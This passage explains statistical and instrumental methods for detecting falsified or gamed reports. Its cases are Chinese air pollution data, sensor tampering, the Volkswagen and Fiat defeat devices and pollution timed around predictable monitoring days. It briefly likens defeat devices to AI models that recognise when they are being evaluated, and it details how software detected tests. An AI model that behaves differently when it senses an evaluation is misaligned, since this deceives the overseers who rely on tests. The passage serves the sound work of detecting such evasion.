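3. The analyst follows both curves to the limit and takes the difference between the logarithms of their heights, θ = ln *f*₊ − ln *f*₋, where *f*₊ is the height just above the limit and *f*₋ the height just below. A negative θ means that too few values lie just above.

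In a simplified case that ignores the slope, 120 days fall in the bin just below the limit and 60 in the bin just above. The logarithms of these counts differ by ln(120/60) = 0.69. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance, is about √(1/120 + 1/60) = 0.16. The drop is therefore 4.4 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about six times in a million. With 12 days and 6 days, the difference would still be 0.69, but the standard error would be 0.5, so the test would not flag it.

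The curves matter when the slope is steep. If the counts fell by 30% from each bin to the next, honest reports would put 84 days in the bin after the one with 120, so only the gap between 84 and 60 would be suspicious.

In McCrary's simulations of smooth data, the test wrongly found a jump 4% to 7% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%. But the result depends on the bandwidth. For particulates in Jinan, Ghanem and Zhang obtained a t-statistic (θ divided by its standard error) of −1.4 with the narrowest of three bandwidths and −3.8 with the widest. Anything below −1.645 counts as a flag. McCrary thinks it best to choose the bandwidth by eye, with an automatic rule as a guide, and to report how far the choice departs from the rule, but this leaves an analyst some freedom to get the result they want.

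Passing the test is weak evidence of honesty. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests of this kind on data from 36 published studies, and in over 44% of the tests the data could not rule out an upward jump of 50% at the limit.

### What the tests found in China

*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined the air pollution index in 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009. The cities reported 1,005 days at exactly 100 and 509 at 101. McCrary's test gave a log difference of −0.776 with a standard error of 0.029, so days just above the limit were less than half as common as days just below. The gap widened from −0.41 in 2000–2002 to −0.96 in 2003–2006, after the award was given a numerical target.

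However, the number of days can jump from one index value to the next without any cheating, because the conversion from concentrations changes at certain values. For sulphur dioxide, one index point covers 0.002 milligrams per cubic metre just below 100 and 0.0065 just above. Unfalsified sulphur dioxide readings should therefore produce about three times as many days at 101 as at 100, which could hide a real shortage of days above the limit. For particulates, the conversion changes at 50 but not at 100, and each point just above 50 covers twice as wide a range as each point just below. The cities reported 1,408 days at 50 and 2,034 at 51, and the conversion probably explains most of the increase.

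When Chen and colleagues converted the index back to particulate concentrations, the jump at the limit remained (−0.64). It changed much less after 2003 than it had in the raw index, going from −0.52 to −0.69, so the award target probably mattered less than the raw index suggests. The index also takes only whole-number values, and the conference paper *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) warns that conventional tests can perform poorly on such data.

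Ghanem and Zhang avoided the conversion altogether. They obtained confidential daily concentrations of all three pollutants for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. The journal version of their study, Ghanem and Zhang (2014), reports a suspicious jump in particulates in about half the cities. In the 2013 draft, 52 cities fall below the 5% cut-off, when chance would produce five or six. (The draft's text counts 61, apparently by including nine that miss the cut-off.)

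Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide are a useful comparison because they seldom determined the index, so a city had little to gain by altering their readings. The draft's introduction reports no evidence of altered readings for either gas. That is right for nitrogen dioxide, where 5 cities fail the test, about as many as chance would produce, but it is an overstatement for sulphur dioxide, where 19 fail.

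Another 11 cities have significant particulate jumps in the wrong direction, with too many days just above the limit. Zibo's jump is very strong (t = 5.9), although no city gained anything this way. If these jumps were noise, a similar number of the 52 flags would probably be false positives. But noise seems unlikely, because Ghanem and Zhang found almost no jumps at two arbitrary limits that carried no reward. The jumps may instead come from how the draft bins days at exactly 0.150 milligrams. Such a day had an index of 100 and counted as a blue-sky day, but the formula in the draft's appendix puts it in the first bin above the limit. A city that often reported exactly 0.150 would then show a jump in the wrong direction.

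To find out when the misreporting happened, Ghanem and Zhang matched 13 pairs of neighbouring cities in the same province. They compared the two cities' indices on days with the same visibility, wind, temperature and rain, which weather stations had recorded independently of the city governments. In nine pairs, the indices differed under some conditions, mostly on clear, still days. In one weather category, Xi'an reported almost no days between 100 and 125. They suggest that residents would recognise a false report on a hazy day, and that cities have less need to misreport on a windy day because wind clears the pollution. The method assumes that neighbouring cities with the same weather have equally clean air, which may not be true if one has more factories.

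To study timing within the year, Chen and colleagues divided the number of blue-sky days a city still needed on 30 September by the number of days left. Among cities in the year they won the award, those that needed 60% of the remaining days were 6.2 percentage points more likely to report particulates just below the limit than those that needed 10%, and 3.0 points less likely to report them just above it. These effects are large, since only 5.9% of all days fell in the band below the limit and 2.3% in the band above. But the jump at the limit in winning cities was as large after the award as before, although no city had ever lost the title. The annual points may have maintained the incentive.

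### How many days, and whose careers

The size of the jump doesn't measure how much a city falsified. Changing ten days' readings from 101 to 100 produces a bigger jump than changing ten readings spread between 101 and 115 to values spread between 93 and 100. In *Turning a Blind Eye?*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2018) instead estimated the number of falsified days. They set aside the exact values of all readings near the limit (index values of roughly 93 to 115) and fitted a flexible curve to the rest. The curve predicts how many days would have counted as blue-sky if reporting had been honest, and the estimate is the number of reported blue-sky days in excess of that prediction.

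The estimate was 8.5 days per city per year, or 3.1% of reported blue-sky days. Under the scoring rule, that many days were worth about 0.85 of a point out of 20. The published version, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (2020), estimates a ten-year total of 208 days for Beijing. The other cities average 94 days, and the highest total among them is 396. These estimates depend on the curve having the right shape in the region that the analysts left out, and they miss any falsification farther from the limit.

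Ghanem and colleagues then searched 48 characteristics of mayors and party secretaries for predictors of the falsified share. Their procedure selected only one, whether the party secretary had a degree from an elite university. The party secretary is the most powerful official in a Chinese city, and cities whose secretaries had elite degrees had about 2.4 more falsified days a year. Ghanem and colleagues suggest that these officials had better connections and therefore more to gain from a clean record. The correlation between falsification and later promotion was 0.11 for these secretaries and −0.05 for the others. Both correlations are very weak, and they don't show that any secretary ordered or knew of a false report. The career explanation is plausible, but the scoring rule is better evidence of a motive than the promotions.

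### Avoiding a limit and lying about it

A city can also get under the limit by cleaning its air. Some governments closed factories for a few days or restricted traffic when they were short of blue-sky days. Ghanem and Zhang do not count this as manipulation, since the pollution really falls. They accept that these measures would make days cluster below 100, but argue that they should not produce a sharp jump at the limit. Pollution also depends on the weather, which a city cannot control, so levels after a clean-up will fall on both sides of the limit.

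A rough calculation supports Chen and colleagues. Suppose a city aims for an air pollution index of 95, and the weather varies the result along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. There would be only 6% more days at 100 than at 101, but in their data there were 97% more. To produce that gap through real cuts in pollution, the city would have to hit its target with a standard deviation of less than 3 points. Incomes in Danish tax records cluster more gradually around the points where the tax rate rises, even though reports from third parties leave little room for lying.

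Chen and colleagues also looked for a jump in visibility and in satellite measurements of haze, which might appear if cities had really held pollution just under the limit. The satellite data showed none, and visibility jumped only at round numbers, because observers estimate it by eye. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because haze tracks the index only loosely and could vary smoothly even if pollution really jumped.

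The argument is weakest for measures a city takes late in the day and close to the monitor. The index averages 24 hours, so after 20 hours an official could know most of the result. Lowering a final 102 to 100 would then require the last four hours to be 12 points cleaner, which is hard across a whole city but perhaps not around a monitoring station. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* mentions concerns that local governments sprayed water near the stations. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes research that found official documents from 72 cities mentioning measures near monitors, such as dust suppression and traffic restrictions. Such a reading is accurate at the station but misleading about the city, and the matched pairs can't rule it out because spraying lowers the index without clearing the air elsewhere.

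Cities could also choose which hours to count. The rules required only 12 valid hours a day for particulates, so a city could discard the dirtiest hours and claim the equipment had failed. The remaining readings would all be true, but discarding the rest would still be falsification if the equipment had been working.

A city could produce so many days at 100 by spraying alone only if it sprayed precisely, at several stations, year after year. Falsified or discarded readings more likely explain most of the jump, though this isn't proven for any particular city.

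The same inference fails where people control the measured quantity exactly. McCrary found that bills in the US House of Representatives passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two. The votes were counted correctly, but members can bargain over them, and the bills that reach the floor tend to be those expected to pass narrowly. He found no such jump in popular elections to the House, where no one can arrange thousands of secret ballots so exactly. He also gives a hypothetical employer who stays at 14 workers because a discrimination law applies from 15. Similarly, an AI developer decides how long to train a model, so a cluster of models just under a training-compute threshold could reflect lawful avoidance.

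| What the organisation does | Pattern at the limit | Is the report true? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts traffic across the city to clean the air | Cluster below, no sharp jump | Yes |
| Stays at 14 workers to avoid a law that starts at 15 | Sharp jump | Yes |
| Lowers readings that narrowly miss the limit | Sharp jump | No |
| Subtracts the same amount from every reading | No jump | No |

The last row is a serious gap, because a city can falsify its reports without creating a jump by subtracting a constant from its readings or moving a monitor to a cleaner district. Ghanem and Zhang consider falsification without a jump unlikely because a city would need to know the distribution of its pollution over the whole period, but neither of these methods requires that knowledge. They acknowledge that proving a city falsified its data would take an independent, direct measurement of its pollution. Greenstone,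 He and colleagues report that when China later installed automatic monitors, reported pollution rose while satellite measurements of the air did not change.

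## Checking reports against independent instruments

A city that takes 20% off every pollution reading will pass both a digit test and a discontinuity test. The falsification can be exposed by an independent measurement, which is a measurement of the same quantity by an instrument or party that the reporter does not control. The null model is only that the two measurements agree, apart from their known errors, so the analyst does not have to work out what honest figures should look like. The gap between the measurements also shows how far off a report is, which the size of a jump at a limit does not.

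### What a valid comparison needs

The two instruments have to measure the same quantity in the same place at the same time, and the analyst has to know how large their errors are. Few pairs meet all four conditions, so readings often differ even when nobody has falsified them. A chimney sensor measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the exhaust gas, whereas a satellite measures the total amount in the column of air below it. A monitor beside a main road reads higher than one in a park. A satellite passes over a power station at one time of day, while the station's monthly figure covers every hour. Sensors also give wrong readings when they clog, drift or break.

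Random errors are fairly easy to deal with because they average out. Suppose the air contains 100 micrograms of particulates per cubic metre, and two monitors take hourly readings, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 10. The difference between two honest readings then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. Honest readings would differ by 35 or more about once in 75 hours, so a single report 35 below the other monitor's reading is only mildly suspicious. Over 100 hours with independent errors, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to 1.4, so an average shortfall of 35 is unmistakable.

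Averaging does not remove a constant offset, though. If one monitor reads 5 too low because of its calibration or location, the average difference after 100 hours is still about 5, which is now 3.5 standard deviations. Researchers studying Chinese air pollution have therefore mostly looked for changes in the gap between two measurements rather than the gap itself. This protects honest reporters, but it can miss a reporter who understates every figure by the same proportion throughout.

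### Taking the data out of local hands

Until 2012, local environmental bureaus in China collected readings from their monitors and passed them to the central government, which did not validate them. The government then connected the monitors to a network that sends every reading to Beijing and to public websites in real time. It ordered 74 heavily polluted cities to join by 1 January 2013 and another 116 by 1 January 2014. The cities got new sensors for some pollutants, but the equipment for coarse particulates stayed the same.

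Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used automation as a natural experiment on 654 stations in 123 cities. They compared each station's reported particulates just before and just after automation, allowing for season and weather. Since the sensor was the same, its calibration could not explain a difference. The reported level jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the average after automation and about 41% of the cities' reported average for 2012.

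The weak point of the design is that the two measurements come from different times, so the air itself might have changed. Most cities switched to automated monitoring on 1 January, in the most polluted season. Satellite measurements of haze are the best evidence against this explanation. They show no jump at the switch, and neither do the readings from US consulates. Automation also brought a stricter rule, which required 20 hours of data instead of 12 for a valid daily figure. But the jump also appeared at stations that had been missing few readings before, so the rule alone does not explain it. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and got similar ones when they adjusted for weather in other ways. They found a jump in the satellite data for one subsample, but it was too small to matter.

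Greenstone and colleagues compared stations that switched to automated monitoring in January 2013 with the nearest stations in cities that switched a year later. Reported particulate levels stayed roughly 24% to 32% higher at the automated stations throughout the year, although the estimate for the last six months is only borderline significant.

Not every city had been under-reporting. In the 74 cities with unbroken data, the estimated change after automation was positive in more than 70% and significantly so in 33, compared with about two expected by chance. The increase exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 cities. At one station in Zhuzhou, reported particulates averaged about 11 micrograms before automation, with hardly any variation. Afterward they were several times higher and varied from day to day. Little changed at a station in Beijing. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger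 increases. The average increase across the 74 cities was 28.9 micrograms, or 17.1 when more precise estimates are given more weight, so the headline figure of 35 may be somewhat high.

Even the lower figure suggests far more misreporting than the eight or nine falsified blue-sky days a year that Ghanem, Shen and Zhang estimated for the preceding decade. The two estimates cover different periods, but a shortfall this large in the average means that many cities were also lowering readings that were far from the limit.

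Residents seem to have acted on the new figures. Online searches for face masks tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 28%. The searches increased more in the cities that had been under-reporting, which would make sense if people there had believed the old numbers. Greenstone and colleagues caution that news coverage of pollution grew at the same time, perhaps most in those cities, and that they can't separate its effect from that of automation.

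### A rival monitor at the embassy

The US embassy in Beijing installed its own monitor in 2008 and posted the readings on Twitter every hour, and several consulates followed. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared these readings with the Chinese government's in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Shenyang from January 2015 to June 2017, after automation. They used fine particulates, the only pollutant that both sides measured. They averaged the readings from each city's 8 to 12 government stations, most of them within 10 kilometres of the US monitor, and gave the nearest stations the most weight.

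They began by fitting a straight line to all 101,245 pairs of hourly readings:

embassy reading = 4.42 + 1.016 × government reading.

The 4.42 is highly significant, but Turiel and Kaufmann do not treat it as evidence of misreporting. US missions tend to be in city centres, where the air is dirtier, and the government stations are more spread out.

They then looked for single hours that did not fit the usual relationship. Their procedure adds a separate term to the equation for each hour and keeps it only if the reading's distance from the line is statistically significant at the 1% level. Chance should produce about 1,012 such hours, but they found 1,390. The government's reading was too low in 68% of them. Shanghai had no more of these hours than chance would produce, and its readings were too high about as often as they were too low.

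These numbers imply that the government's reading was too low in about 940 hours and too high in about 450. If honest divergences are equally common in both directions, about 490 of the low readings are unexplained, or 0.5% of all hours.

The gaps were most common when pollution was high. In Guangzhou, the method flagged 33 of the 59 hours in which the consulate measured more than 180 micrograms, and in those flagged hours the government's figure was on average 41% lower. Turiel and Kaufmann think this timing suggests deliberate misreporting, because broken sensors or odd weather would produce clusters of gaps at other times too.

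The timing is weaker evidence of misreporting than they suggest. If a lorry idles outside the consulate, the consulate's monitor will record a spike that does not appear in the average of ten government stations. The procedure will flag the government's reading for that hour as too low, and the hour will also count as highly polluted, because the consulate's reading defines pollution. Gaps would therefore correlate somewhat with pollution even if nobody had misreported anything. Measuring pollution with a third instrument would avoid the problem.

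Turiel and Kaufmann tested the method on cases where they thought they knew whether the data had been falsified. In Taiwan, where they assumed reporting was honest, they compared five pairs of neighbouring stations and found no surplus of divergences in any pair. They also tested it on Xinyu and Xinyang, two Chinese cities where the environment ministry had caught officials tampering with one station in September and October 2017. For those months the method found 106 divergences in Xinyu and 93 in Xinyang, when chance would produce about 71 and 57. It found no surplus in either city after the officials were caught, but it flagged 7 of the 20 earlier two-month periods. Turiel and Kaufmann infer that the tampering had started long before, but some of these flags could be false positives, since nobody has confirmed what happened in those months.

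Nobody can extend the comparison with new embassy readings, because the US government stopped publishing them on 4 March 2025, citing its budget, although the monitors were still running (CBS News, *State Department suspends reporting air quality levels*). Hasan and Myllyvirta's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* reports that this weakened monitoring in 44 countries and left six with no monitoring. Within the United States, SEJ's *America’s Air Monitors Are Disappearing* (2026) reports that Louisiana and other states have passed laws restricting the use of air data that communities collect themselves.

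### Did automation end the misreporting?

Turiel and Kaufmann present their result as a challenge to studies that concluded misreporting had ended after 2012. Their result is compatible with the automation study, because Greenstone and colleagues compared reports before and after automation and so showed only that misreporting fell. If some under-reporting continued, it would be in their "after" figures, and there would have been more under-reporting before automation than they estimated.

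The sizes are also very different. The average divergence that Turiel and Kaufmann found was 12.9 micrograms, or about 0.2 when averaged over all hours, compared with the jump of 35 at automation. Their method can't detect steady under-reporting, because the fitted line already includes it, but the line does give a rough limit on its size. At a government reading of 50, the line predicts an embassy reading of about 55. Even if location explained none of this gap, the government's figures would be only about a tenth too low. The comparison between the two studies is rough, since they cover different particulates and the five cities are among China's largest.

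The incentives had also changed. From 2013 the central government judged cities on their annual average particulates instead of blue-sky days. Moving a reading from just above the old limit to just below it now gave a city almost no benefit, and Greenstone and colleagues found no clustering at the limits after automation. Cutting the worst peaks lowers an annual average much more. Most likely, automation ended most of the under-reporting, and a few officials then found another way to under-report.

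### Yarn in the sensor

Automatic transmission protects a reading only after the sensor has produced it, so it can't prevent tampering with the sensor itself. In February 2016 the authorities moved a monitoring station in the Chang'an district of Xi'an to a university roof. According to the court summary published by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, a local official used the move to obtain the station's key and memorise its password. He and his colleagues repeatedly entered the station and stuffed cotton yarn into the samplers, which restricted the airflow. The station automatically sent the resulting false readings to Beijing every hour.

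Comparison with neighbouring stations exposed the false readings. On the evening of 5 March, coarse particulates at the station fell from 361 to 213 micrograms in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, the station's reading jumped from 188 to 426 within an hour, while readings at the others barely changed. The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures during an audit. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that a station in another district showed about 15 micrograms of fine particulates when others nearby showed more than four times as much.

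The centre could use the gap between stations to decide where to look, but the gap did not prove intent, since a blocked inlet produces low readings whether or not the blockage is deliberate. The proof came from the investigation. Police found cut-up cotton masks in the office of the head of monitoring, two defendants had deleted surveillance footage, and the officials admitted what they had done. The court sentenced five people from Chang'an to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

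The neighbouring stations were useful as a second measurement only because the officials had not tampered with them. Someone with access to every station in a city could lower all the readings together, and comparing them would not reveal the tampering.

Factories have tampered with their own sensors too. Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that the environment ministry inspected 8,500 firms in 18 northern cities and found that more than 3,100 had altered their real-time emissions data. At one porcelain manufacturer, the altered monitor showed negative sulphur dioxide emissions.

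Changing the air around a sensor is harder to classify. In 2025, critics accused Delhi's government of spraying water around monitoring stations. They also accused it of switching some stations off when pollution peaked (The Star, *India’s capital accused of tampering with air quality readings*, 2025). The ruling party replied that the spraying was ordinary dust control (Business Today, *Delhi Pollution Row*, 2025). Monitors a few streets away could show whether the spraying cleaned the city's air or only the air at the stations, but not why officials ordered it.

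### Power stations from orbit

In July 2014 China tightened the limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power stations, which measure it with automatic sensors in their own chimneys. The maximum fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most regions, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked the reports of 256 plants in four provinces against measurements from a NASA satellite, which no official could tamper with. After the deadline, the reported concentrations fell by 13.9% on average.

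The satellite cannot isolate one chimney. Karplus and colleagues averaged its readings over a circle with a radius of 35 kilometres around each plant, and most such circles contain several plants. They therefore limited the comparison to 35 relatively isolated plants, each with at least half of the coal-fired capacity in its circle. These reported a fall of 36.8%, and the satellite showed 18.3%, about half as much. (The study measures changes in logarithms, which overstate large falls. In ordinary percentages these are about 31% and 17%.)

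The satellite could show only half of the reported reduction even if the reports were accurate, because it measures all the sulphur dioxide in the circle around each plant. If a plant produces half of that sulphur dioxide and cuts its emissions by 40%, the total falls by only 20%. The results from the regions with the milder limit support this explanation. The satellite showed 64% of the reported fall across those regions, but all of it for the most isolated plants, which had at least 70% of the capacity in their circle (27.0% against a reported 26.8%).

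The regions with the strictest limit look very different:

| Isolated plants | New limit (mg/m³) | Reported change | Change in satellite data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder regions | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Strictest regions | 50 | −50.9% | +0.4% |

The isolated plants had about the same share of local capacity in both groups, just over 80%, so other power stations are unlikely to explain the difference. Karplus and colleagues also found no increase in reported concentrations at nearby factories that could have offset a real reduction. Plants in the strictest regions reported much better compliance after gaps in their data, which averaged 19 days, but plants elsewhere did not. The researchers consider falsification plausible, particularly because the penalties for it had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit.

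But the plants could instead have shifted production to boilers without sensors. Every figure they reported would then have been true, even though total pollution had not fallen. The plants in the strictest regions also reported breaking the new limit about half the time, so it is unlikely that all of them falsified their reports.

The evidence from these regions is also limited. It consists of 190 monthly observations, probably from only about seven plants, and the estimate of the reported fall has a standard error of 24 percentage points. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is about two standard errors, just enough to flag the discrepancy at the usual 5% level.

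A similar mismatch has appeared where nobody suspected fraud. *Evolution of SO2 and NOx Emissions from Several Large Combustion Plants* compared reported emissions with satellite readings at power stations in Europe, and found that the reported emissions fell more steeply than the readings at several of them. The time of day of the satellite's pass and other emission sources nearby may explain the difference, according to the study. An overseer who wants to check one country's plants by satellite should therefore first measure the mismatch at plants with trustworthy reports, as Turiel and Kaufmann tried to do with Taiwan.

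Independent measurements can also support a self-report. China aimed to cut national emissions of nitrogen oxides by 10% between 2010 and 2015, and outsiders had reason to doubt the official figures. In *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals*, De Foy, Lu and Streets (2016) examined 11 years of satellite data for 18 pollution hotspots. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose until about 2011 and then fell sharply, which agreed well with the official inventories.

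## Defeat devices and tests that can be recognised

An independent instrument exposes a false reading, but it will confirm an accurate reading that is unrepresentative. Suppose a diesel car cleans its exhaust thoroughly during the official emissions test and hardly at all on the road. Two laboratories with separate equipment will get the same correct result for the test. Statistical tests on the reported numbers will also find nothing wrong, because nobody has invented numbers or moved a reading under a limit.

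The null model is that the car behaves the same during the test as at other times, after allowing for differences in conditions. The allowance is needed because even a car without a defeat device emits more on a steep hill or a cold morning than in a warm laboratory.

A mechanism that makes a product perform better when it senses an official test is usually called a defeat device, although legal definitions differ. A product can behave differently in a test only if the test differs from normal use in some way that affects the product. The same is true of AI models that recognise when someone is evaluating them. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early case of a product behaving differently in a test. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised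 carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Official tests missed the excess because they ran with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Regulators test cars on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn on rollers. The driver follows a fixed speed profile, so every car has covered almost the same distance by any given second. The main American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 kilometres. Regulators publish the profile so that anyone can repeat the test, but this means carmakers also know exactly what a test looks like.

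Contag and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen used this information. They studied the software of the engine control unit, a small computer made by Bosch that runs the engine, and technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. The software worked in four steps.

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The limits were so wide (−50 to 140°C for the temperatures) that nearly every journey began in test mode.
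2. The software then kept track of the distance driven and of the time since the car had first exceeded a set speed.
3. For each official test on its list, it held two curves, which gave the shortest and longest distance a car in that test could have covered by each moment. If the actual distance fell outside the curves, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the journey.
4. Once it had ruled out every test on the list, it switched the engine to road mode.

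A car in the American city test averages 34 kilometres an hour and covers 5.7 kilometres in ten minutes. A car on a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour covers 16.7 kilometres in the same time, so the software could quickly rule out the city test.

Starting cars in test mode was the safe choice for Volkswagen, because a car that left test mode during a test might fail. Staying in test mode on an ordinary journey only meant that the car ran cleanly for a little longer. The detection could therefore be crude, as long as it almost never mistook a test for a journey.

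Volkswagen's test-detection software became less crude over the years. The documents from 2005 and 2006 contain no distance curves. Those from 2007 list five tests, those from 2009 seven, and some later versions ten. One of the later pairs of curves was so loose that it fitted ten different official tests. Loose curves also fit more ordinary driving, which may be why Volkswagen added a steering-wheel check. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second, the software ruled out a test, because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered. The check appears in Passat software from December 2014, when California's air regulator was already investigating the company.

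The mode affected fuel injection, exhaust gas recirculation and other parts of the engine. Recirculation feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, which greatly reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot. A filter catches the soot, and more soot wears it out faster. According to New York State's legal complaint, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. Running cleanly all the time would have required a better filter or expensive replacements. The software instead reserved the cleaner settings for tests. On the road, it sharply reduced recirculation or turned it off, according to *Crossley Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft Summary*, an outline of the English case against the company. This raised nitrogen oxide emissions to as much as 40 times the permitted level, according to the New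 York complaint.

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed defeat devices in 11 million diesel vehicles. It has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

### Measuring cars on the road

The evidence that led to this admission came from researchers at West Virginia University, who tested three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in 2014 as *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They connected a portable analyser inside each car to the exhaust pipe and drove five routes in California, covering motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove one of the cars from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

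The American limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW X5, stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly rural route. Both Volkswagens met the limit when the researchers tested them on rollers in the Californian regulator's laboratory.

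Three cars are far too few to estimate how common such gaps are, but the study's finding didn't depend on that estimate. The excess appeared on every route and was much larger than hills or traffic could plausibly explain. The BMW, also a diesel, served as a rough control. It mostly stayed within the limit on the same roads with the same analyser, so neither the routes nor the equipment accounted for the Volkswagens' results.

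The road measurements could not show why the two cars' emissions were so high. A faulty catalyst or a badly adjusted engine can also raise emissions, although such a fault would normally raise them in the laboratory too. On 18 September 2015, more than a year after the study, the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen of evading its tests.

Regulators can also expose some defeat devices in the laboratory by changing the test. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X relied on a timer. The car has a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides and must be purged every few minutes, which uses extra fuel. The software purged the catalyst less often once 26 minutes and 40 seconds had passed since the engine started. Official tests take about that long or less. A regulator who left the car running on the rollers for an hour should see its emissions rise. Fiat Chrysler had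 denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. The denial could be literally true, because a timer runs the same way on the road.

### Reading the software

Contag and colleagues also wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searches for Volkswagen's type of device. It examines firmware images (copies of the software and settings installed in an engine control unit) without running the engine or the software.

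Engine software uses many curves to look up settings, such as how much fuel to inject at a given speed. CurveDiff therefore searches for places where the program looks up the same input (the time) in two different curves and compares both results with the same third value (the distance). It then extracts the two curves and checks whether any official test fits between them. It ignores the last 10% of each test because some curves ended early, at a point where switching to road mode would probably no longer affect the result.

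The tool completed its analysis of 924 images (the paper's introduction gives 926) and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44%. At least one test profile was active in 333. In the other 73, the code was present but its settings switched off every profile. The researchers also confirmed that test mode changed the settings for exhaust gas recirculation in 247 images. The analysis took less than two minutes per image on average, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers.

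The 44% applies only to this collection of software, not to cars on the road. Most of the images came from Volkswagen's repair portal and from tuning websites, and one car model can have many software versions. Contag and colleagues report no results for engines known to have no defeat device, so the false-positive rate is unknown. It is probably low, because they checked some of the results by hand and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for an engine to store distance limits that follow an official test minute by minute.

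Low power is a bigger problem, because CurveDiff detects only devices that compare the journey with stored curves. It can't find a timer like Fiat's, which the researchers discovered by reading the technical documents, or a device that senses a test from the engine's load. A carmaker that knew about the tool could switch to one of these. Measuring emissions on the road is much slower, but it works however the device recognises a test, provided the car doesn't recognise the road measurement too.

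### When the test follows a calendar

Anyone can recognise a test without special software if regulators announce its date in advance. The United States monitors particulates in outdoor air partly with filters, which staff collect and weigh. Running a site every day cost about $41,000 a year by a 1993 estimate, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. Hundreds of sites therefore used the six-day schedule, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the dates before each year began. Counties that exceed the air-quality limits face tighter rules for their factories and can lose federal money for roads.

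Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to estimate particle pollution on the other five days. The satellite passes over daily at about 10:30 a.m. and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. The standard error was 0.4 percentage points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

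The schedule itself makes most other explanations unlikely. A six-day cycle falls on each weekday once every 42 days, so differences between weekdays should average out, and there is no reason for weather to follow the same cycle. The gap was still 1.6% after Zou adjusted for temperature, wind, rain, weekday, month, year and site.

Two further comparisons tested whether the monitors were responsible. Zou found no significant gap around sites that measured every day, where avoiding the monitored day is impossible. This is weak support, because the 95% confidence interval, about −1.3% to 1.8%, doesn't exclude a gap as large as the one at the six-day sites. The 490 sites that closed provide better evidence. The national calendar continued after each closure, so Zou could still identify the days when the site would have operated. The gap was 2.1% while the sites were open and −0.1% afterwards.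 After the closures, pollution rose mainly on the formerly monitored days, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution on those days rather than moving it to others.

The gap was also largest when the incentive was strongest. It exceeded 7% when fine particulates in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and disappeared when the air had recently been clean. If the satellite's percentages also hold at ground level, a 1.6% gap means that a six-day site understates average pollution by about 1.3%, too little to matter in most places. A 7% gap would mean an understatement of 5% to 6%, which could matter to a county near the limit.

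It is less clear who was responsible. One factory can seldom change a whole county's air, and factories don't usually have last month's readings, so Zou suspected local governments. Many of them issue warnings when they expect bad air and ask residents to drive less. These warnings were 10% more likely to begin on monitored days, a difference of about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products manufacturers, which usually have spare capacity and can easily move production to another day. This fits deliberate timing, but it doesn't prove that any particular official or factory planned around the calendar. Some counties had cleaner air on unmonitored days, possibly because of pollution blown in from elsewhere.

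None of this involves a false report, because the air really was cleaner on the monitored days. An unpredictable schedule would prevent such timing, but Zou doubts it would stay secret, since the local staff who handle the filters would need to know the dates. More frequent monitoring looks more practical. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant.

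### What counts as a defeat device

Road tests can show that a car behaves differently outside the laboratory, and software analysis can show how, but neither directly shows what anyone intended. Even in Volkswagen's case, responsibility was divided. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch wrote the code and that the carmakers activated it through the settings they chose. How much intent matters in court depends on how the law defines a defeat device.

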